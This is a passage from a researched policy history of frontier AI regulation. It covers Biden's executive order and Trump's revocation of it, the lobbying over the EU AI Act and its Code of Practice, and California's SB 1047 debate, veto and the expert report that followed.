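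Biden seems to have become interested in AI in March 2023, when his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a 2024 article in Wired, traces the executive order back to that demonstration. According to Quartz, Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal. That ceremony was on 21 March, the day before the date on the pause letter, so the letter is unlikely to have prompted the demonstration.

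*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) collected more stories from Biden's staff. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard that a few seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice. He told Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, that they couldn't move at "a normal government pace". At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about. A final meeting about the order, scheduled for half an hour, took 70 minutes. These accounts came from aides who were promoting the order on the day Biden signed it and naturally wanted him to look engaged. But the order includes measures on labelling AI-generated content, which fits their claim that the fakes had made an impression on him.

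Reed had spent years campaigning against social media companies and thought Washington had regulated them far too late. In the spring of 2023 he invited Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House. They warned him that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that people would soon be unable to tell what was real. He also had little faith in Congress, which had failed to pass a privacy law in 2022. When he talked about AI, he gave fraud as much weight as homemade biological weapons and said his job was "to lose sleep over both".

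According to The Blaze's summary of an NBC News report, Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden that June, advised Biden's staff on the order and helped prepare the ground for the companies' commitments.

Of the outside groups, labour and civil rights organisations most clearly influenced the executive order. The administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had addressed discrimination by algorithms in October 2022, and these groups feared that officials would lose interest in the subject as attention turned to chatbots. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Politico Magazine in late summer 2023 that she and her allies were trying to prevent this. The order cited the Blueprint and told agencies to look into discrimination in areas such as housing, and Givens said she was "thrilled". Her group got much of what it had said it wanted, but it was defending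 an existing policy that Reed had overseen, and he might have kept it anyway.

The order therefore offered something to people who disagreed about which risks mattered. According to a Politico article quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), the order's enormous scope suggested an attempt to "paper over" the tension between rival groups, some of them influential among Democrats. The two open letters may have added to the sense of urgency, but none of these officials attributed any particular provision to them.

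### The dispute over funded advisers

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation published that autumn, suggested another explanation for official interest in extreme risks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

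The fellows worked through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The three senators who ran the AI forums with Chuck Schumer each had a fellow on their staff, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would push Congress towards licensing, which would protect the leading companies, and away from addressing harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

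Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that strict rules would cost rich companies more than small ones. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and that the fellows disagreed about it. But according to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though applicants did not need any particular worldview. Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was working on licences.

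On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Blumenthal's staff may therefore have seen the idea before Altman publicly proposed licences to the senator's subcommittee nearly four weeks later. RAND, a think tank, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, but said the funding had not influenced its recommendations. The companies did not all support licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June.

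Politico did not claim that Horizon's fellows had drafted the executive order. Buchanan is a more direct link between Open Philanthropy and the order. Before he joined the administration, he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The money probably helped ensure that people who understood computing power, and worried about it, were available when Biden needed staff. It is harder to argue that the money bought a particular rule, because the order did not include the licences that Raji feared and it put new duties on Anthropic and OpenAI.

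### How Trump undid it

Agencies had carried out much of the order by the time Biden left office. The reporting rule was due within 90 days, and Prabhakar said in Levy's *Meet the Woman Who Showed President Biden ChatGPT* (2024) that the administration had met every 90-day deadline. Buchanan estimates that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to work on AI.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders, in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). He did not have to consult Congress, seek public comment or offer a replacement. The instruction to collect reports from developers had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made reporting routine, but it had not finalized it. To repeal a final regulation, Trump's officials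 would normally have had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that could survive in court.

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it, so Trump signed another order three days later (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that had followed from Biden's order, and to suspend or change those that conflicted with his own policy of removing barriers to AI.

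The AI Safety Institute at NIST survived the change of administration. The Commerce Department had set it up to do much of the testing that Biden wanted, but his order had not created it, and the new administration found it useful. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and voluntary agreements with companies. Its position is still weak because the Senate bill that would have established it in law expired before Trump took office.

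The July 2023 commitments also remained in place, at least formally. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered largely the same issues, and Congress has passed none. Trump had nothing to revoke because the commitments had never been legally enforceable.

Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), that Biden's team had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after they left and that their successors would have to deal with. The Trump administration undid much of that work in its first week. In 2026, however, the campaign group Encode noted press reports that the Trump White House was considering an executive order requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, which Biden had never required. A later president could revoke such an order, or the one Trump signed in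 December 2025 against state AI laws, as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

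## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Unlike Congress and the British Parliament, the EU has passed a binding law on frontier AI, the AI Act. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and developers of the largest ones to also test them and reduce serious risks. The member states agreed on a first version of such rules in November 2022, four months before the pause letter. Scientists and companies wrote open letters about the draft throughout 2023, so we can compare what each side requested with what became law.

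### The drafts before the pause letter

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. This approach works if the maker knows what a product is for, but customers can adapt a general-purpose model to almost anything. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that such models were still niche when officials prepared the law around 2019 and 2020.

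The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first position paper on the AI Act in August 2021. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the draft, according to FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). On 21 March 2022 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a European Parliament hearing that these systems should have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He complained that the current draft would exempt them from regulation altogether (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*).

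France and then the Czech Republic took over the chair and redrafted the text. The resulting version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would require any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose to meet the high-risk requirements, including the ones Tegmark had named. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had decided how to adapt them, which it had to do within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Developers would check their own compliance, and they could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith.

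The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text of the Council's proposal on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the launch of ChatGPT, so neither ChatGPT nor the pause letter can explain it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) dates the proposal to just after the launch, which is when ministers formally adopted it, on 6 December.

Companies were already lobbying against these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported that American technology companies had tried to shift responsibility to the businesses that used their models, and it linked this lobbying to the Council's decision to postpone the hard questions. Industry did not get everything it wanted. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected to any broad coverage of general-purpose AI. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association,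 complained about the postponement because it left the Commission to decide later what developers would have to do.

Members of the European Parliament had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate more urgent. The two rapporteurs, who led Parliament's work on the bill, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They circulated a first draft of duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March 2023, about a week before the date on the pause letter.

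FLI may therefore have influenced the Act more before the organization became famous than afterwards. Tegmark made a specific request in March 2022, and the Council's text met it, at least on paper, by the end of the year. But civil society groups sent a joint letter on general-purpose AI that October, and other specialists had noticed the same gap, so the match at most suggests that FLI had an influence.

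### Parliament's answer to the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter in reply. Its heading was worded as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023), although Parliament had not voted on it. But the signatories included both of the law's rapporteurs and most of the other negotiators, from the Greens to the conservatives.

The members wrote that they shared some of FLI's concerns and agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that AI needed serious political attention, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They did not support a pause, but promised to write rules into the AI Act "specifically tailored to foundation models". They also asked Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI. Rishi Sunak announced one seven weeks later, but did not credit the members with the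 idea.

Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the subject needed attention, Fox News reported. It was probably not the first such signal, given what he and Benifei had already drafted. Tegmark was still delighted, and told Reuters that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In mid-April a group of researchers, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, made a more precise request in a policy brief that 57 people and organisations endorsed, the Mozilla Foundation reported. The researchers wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. Gebru had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and publicly criticised the pause letter. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on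 powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) notes that the members' reply also followed a call from experts to widen the Act.

Not all scientists wanted tougher rules. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open training data, organised a letter in which research institutes, scientists and businesses asked Parliament to regulate moderately. Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that they feared heavy regulation would harm research and leave Europe less secure, since China, Russia and the United States would not restrain themselves in the same way.

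Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They also had to document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models such as ChatGPT also had to disclose AI-generated content, guard against illegal content and summarise the copyrighted material used in training. These duties applied however customers later used the model, which is much closer to what Kak and Gebru's group had wanted than to a pause.

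FLI was right that the EU draft became stronger after its letter, and the members' reply is good evidence that they had read the letter and felt more confident about acting. But they had begun the work earlier, and they didn't adopt the letter's proposals for a pause or for monitoring computation.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

Sixteen days after the vote, more than 150 executives asked EU institutions to revise Parliament's text, Fortune (2023) reported. The heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom signed the letter, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and all three founders of Mistral, a new French company that developed foundation models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, also signed.

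The executives argued that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and that companies would face disproportionate costs and legal risks. They warned that innovative firms would leave, investors would withdraw their money, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. They still wrote that safety testing before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care in development were "requirements that must be enforced". But they wanted the law to contain only broad principles, which a body of experts would put into practice and keep adapting "in dialogue with the economy".

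Brakel and Uuk (2023) replied in *FLI Position Paper*, written for the final negotiations, that computing power, data and talent would decide the fate of European AI, not regulation. They pointed to London's strength in AI. London may show that a city can succeed outside the EU, but that offers little reassurance to a company that has to comply with EU rules. The general point is still reasonable, since Mistral was competing with companies that could spend far more on chips.

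The companies could also make their case in private. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 66% of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament held that year were with corporate interests, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. Industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI. The count comes from a campaign group, and the meetings did not necessarily persuade anyone, since Parliament passed its strict text that same year.

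### Three governments change course

By November, negotiators from Parliament and the Council were close to agreeing on a tiered system, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 10 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy objected to the stricter duties.

Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, described in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of studies of bias. An EU body could write guidelines, but companies would face no penalties until they had repeatedly broken the code.

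Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the governments' change of position on pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm with no obvious reason to share the blog's politics, also attributed the change to domestic AI companies. The governments' proposal also resembles the executives' June letter, which favoured principles, an expert body and flexible guidance. France and Germany would have wanted successful domestic AI companies even without the letter, but the three governments moved in the direction that both the private lobbying and the public letter had favoured.

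Another business letter came too late to have had this effect. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the main French and German industry associations had written to the negotiators to oppose the tiered system. The three governments' paper came out the next day, but they had been objecting for weeks.

Opponents of the governments' paper responded with letters. On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a colleague, with 16 co-signatories, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. In the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that companies regulating themselves might put profit before safety, and that it was unclear who would check on them. They added that a code would reward companies that gambled on doing as little as possible. They asked for the Act "in its original form", although the Commission's original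 proposal had not dealt with foundation models. Two days later another group of experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure". DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by technology associations, came out between the two letters and criticised the provisions that both letters defended.

The Commission had already offered a compromise by 27 November. Developers of powerful models would have to document them and accept official monitoring, which Fortune (2023) called "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands. On 28 November Spain, then chairing the Council, sent the member states a version that became the basis of the final deal (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The experts' letters probably arrived too late to shape either text, though they may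 have made it harder for the three governments to hold out. Parliament's negotiators could refuse any law without binding duties, and the European elections in June left little time.

### What became law

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a long session. Parliament and the Council formally approved the Act the following spring, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Text | Models covered | What developers would have to do |
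|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | Meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce risks, document and register the model |
| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November 2023 | Foundation models | Follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Spanish compromise, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or 10,000 business users | Evaluate and document every model, and reduce systemic risks from the largest |
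| Final Act, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Document every model, and evaluate and reduce systemic risks from the largest |

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model would normally count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it could generate text, images or video.

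The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. Its developer must tell the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

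The EU's compute threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model, trained with about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is well below Biden's threshold but just above the EU's, so its developer would have to carry out all these duties.

Negotiators lowered the threshold for the extra duties tenfold between the Spanish compromise and the final Act, which brought more models under them. But they narrowed the duty to evaluate models from every model to only the largest. Parliament got binding rules, though for many developers they were much lighter than the ones it had voted for.

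FLI got less of its April 2023 plan. The Act uses computation to decide which models need extra care, but it does not require companies to get permission before buying large amounts of it, or require independent auditors to certify models before release. The Commission separately proposed a law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Even that proposal would not have created the strict liability FLI wanted.

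The concerns behind the two open letters appear in the Act's preamble, which lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves among possible systemic risks. A preamble does not create duties, but courts and officials use it to interpret the duties in the law. The rules do not stop a company from training a more powerful model, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, a power that neither AISI nor the US Commerce Department received in 2023.

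### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The Commission asked independent experts to address this in a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025 after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the experts' group on technical ways to reduce risk.

The chapter on safety and security applies to developers of models with systemic risk. They have to consider four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Each company decides in advance how much risk it would accept, then tests its model, and should not release it if the risk is higher. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, and it reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Companies made similar promises in Seoul, but the Commission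 can now check whether a company has a good reason for its choices.

Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties still apply to companies that do not sign, and they have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* is therefore only partly right to argue that the December 2023 deal severely weakened the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The criticism is stronger on the detail, because the Code's drafters decided what an adequate test was, and companies lobbied them hard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

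Scientists' warnings influenced regulation more directly through Bengio's work on the Code than through any of the letters. After publicly calling for rules, he helped draft them, although company representatives also commented on every version.

### Stopping the clock

On 3 July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk AI and general-purpose models. They included the heads of Airbus and Mistral, whose companies had been represented on the 2023 letter. The next day a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period, and the first duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

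The Commission changed its position on high-risk AI in November 2025, when it proposed delaying the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. Campaign groups called its plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights and accused it of adopting the companies' arguments, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. The Omnibus changes to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

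The start date for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026.

They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began on 2 August 2026. The original Act already gave developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules by early October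 2026. Two months without a fine is not evidence of leniency, because the Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and hear its defence.

### Whose letters had more effect?

The 2025 letter is the most likely to have changed an official position. The Commission publicly refused a delay the day after receiving the letter and then proposed one four and a half months later. By the following summer, the companies had much of what they wanted on high-risk AI. But officials might have postponed the duties without any letter, because the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies needed to comply, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules.

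Model developers had a weaker argument for delay because the Code already set out how they could comply. Most large developers had signed it by the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The high-risk rules also affected far more companies, including banks, manufacturers and hospitals, and so had more opponents in every member state.

The companies had earlier helped persuade three of the EU's most powerful governments to oppose binding duties, but the governments failed to keep those duties out of the Act. The executives' 2023 request for an expert body and flexible guidance looks more successful, since the EU now has an AI Office inside the Commission and a Code that experts can update. But their letter doesn't explain much of this outcome, because Parliament had also proposed an AI Office, and in 2022, before the executives wrote, the Council had already planned to leave the details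 until later.

The scientists' letters are even harder to connect to particular provisions. Parliament gave Kak and Gebru's group roughly what they wanted, and the final Act kept the principle that original developers have duties of their own, but members of Parliament had been moving in that direction for months. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Bengio signed the pause letter, and LeCun signed the executives' reply to Parliament. Companies had a lasting advantage because they could repeat their requests in 2025, when politicians were more worried about growth, while the scientists who had won binding rules in 2023 had to defend them.

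The delay left in place the rules that mattered most to people worried about loss of control, but those worried about discrimination in hiring, lending and policing must wait another sixteen months for theirs. Critics of the 2023 letters had expected concerns about discrimination to lose attention, though the delay followed a business campaign that had little to do with fears of extinction.

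## State laws: California's veto, its second attempt, and New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their largest models for catastrophic risks and banned them from releasing any that were unreasonably dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which was the first US state law written for frontier developers. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

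### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it or helping its author promote it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that had organised the extinction statement. That statement, published eight months before the bill was introduced, was a single sentence and proposed no policy.

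The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described their tests. They would also have had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous.

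Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from serious crimes a model committed with little human supervision. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer would not have been allowed to release the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

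Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off. The Future of Life Institute had recommended similar checks in April 2023.

Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough, without needing a licence, though the attorney general could have challenged their decision in court. The bill was therefore weaker than the licensing system Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate, but stronger than the reporting rule in Biden's order.

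### How the committees changed the bill

Early versions of the bill let a developer escape most of the duties by deciding that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls this a "positive safety determination". The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the developer had to decide before training the model, when there was nothing to test.

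In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption. Its staff explained in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that it made little sense to exempt some of the models the bill was about. The committee also required outside audits, at that stage from 2028. An earlier draft had told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably only meant that they should try, and the committee replaced this with a clear ban. It specified that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, need only be able to shut down copies they controlled. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

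This hearing was much more productive than the ones in Washington in 2023, mainly because the legislators were discussing the text of a bill. Critics had to object to particular clauses, which the committee could then rewrite.

The staff analysis is also good evidence that the open letters had reached state legislators. It begins with three paragraphs from a letter by AI company employees, quotes the pause letter at length and gives the extinction statement in full. The staff cited the letters as reasons to regulate but did not propose a pause, and they defended the bill partly by saying it would not ban models above a certain size.

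Companies had more influence on the details. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so officials who set standards in advance might well choose the wrong ones. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product. It wanted each company to write and publish its own protocol. The state would punish companies for lying about their protocols, and a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

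Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, one of the sponsors' lawyers, describes the changes. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers would face fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. They would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" of safety that earlier drafts had demanded. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements and a pricing rule that had little to do with catastrophes.

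Anthropic had asked for most of these changes, but Wiener rejected some of its other requests. He kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. He also added a requirement to publish the audit reports. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and that they appeased a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

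### Letters to the governor

After signing letters about AI in general in 2023, people argued over a specific bill in the summer of 2024, with prominent people on both sides.

On 7 August Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing regime. A year earlier, Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for a licensing regime. They had evidently concluded that a bill without one was the most they could get.

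At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI endorsed the bill on 9 September. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI systems, and xAI's head of legal. Their opinion on feasibility deserves some weight because many of them would have had to do the testing, and some were contradicting their employers.

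OpenAI had announced its opposition on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. The AI Now Institute later noted that Altman had gone from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety measure in fifteen months. That is slightly unfair, because Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency and OpenAI still said it wanted federal rules. But Congress was not about to pass any, so by accepting only federal rules, OpenAI was in practice choosing to have none for the time being.

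Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Start-ups and venture capitalists also objected strongly, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The most damaging opposition probably came from Newsom's own party. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged him to veto the bill. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill ill-informed.

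NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by a coalition, made the opponents' best argument, that the bill regulated the development of models when it should have targeted the people who misused them. Anthropic had already answered this in July, arguing that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

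That answer works well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but less well for one that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill would therefore harm open-source development and university research. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill was a "light touch". Neither side could show how the bill would affect open-source models in practice. The final text would have required developers to consider what other people might do to their models after release, which could have meant not publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. Critics saw this as the bill's worst flaw, while supporters saw it as the bill's purpose.

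In Anthropic's letter to Newsom on 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but feared that Congress would not act in time. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had waited until very late to remove unnecessary burdens.

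### Polls with different questions

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047 three times that summer. Support rose from 59% in early July to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce ran its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The wording explains most of the gap. The institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused a catastrophe and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The Chamber told people that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave California.

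The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, because under the amended bill a company had no duties as a developer unless it had spent $100 million on training a model or $10 million on modifying a covered one. But the institute's description made the bill sound as if it had almost no drawbacks, and few respondents would have known enough to correct either version. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but we can't tell from them whether anyone would have voted against Newsom for vetoing the bill.

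### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown since May, when the Senate passed an earlier version by 32 to 1. The sponsors organised more than 4,000 calls to the governor and collected over 7,000 petition signatures, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

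Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

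Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and disagreed with people who saw no problem or no role for California. He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. These concessions made it harder for him to reject every later bill.

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the debate had forced the major AI companies to be specific about how they could protect the public. This was true of at least Anthropic, which had explained to the legislature in seven pages what kind of law it could support.

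### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state on frontier AI. California Compute notes that the group included Li, the bill's best-known academic critic, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court. Wiener's supporters had reason to worry that the experts would give Newsom an excuse to do nothing.

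In their final report, published on 17 June 2025, the experts recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that companies report serious incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They did not endorse a particular bill, and they avoided the question of who should pay after a catastrophe.

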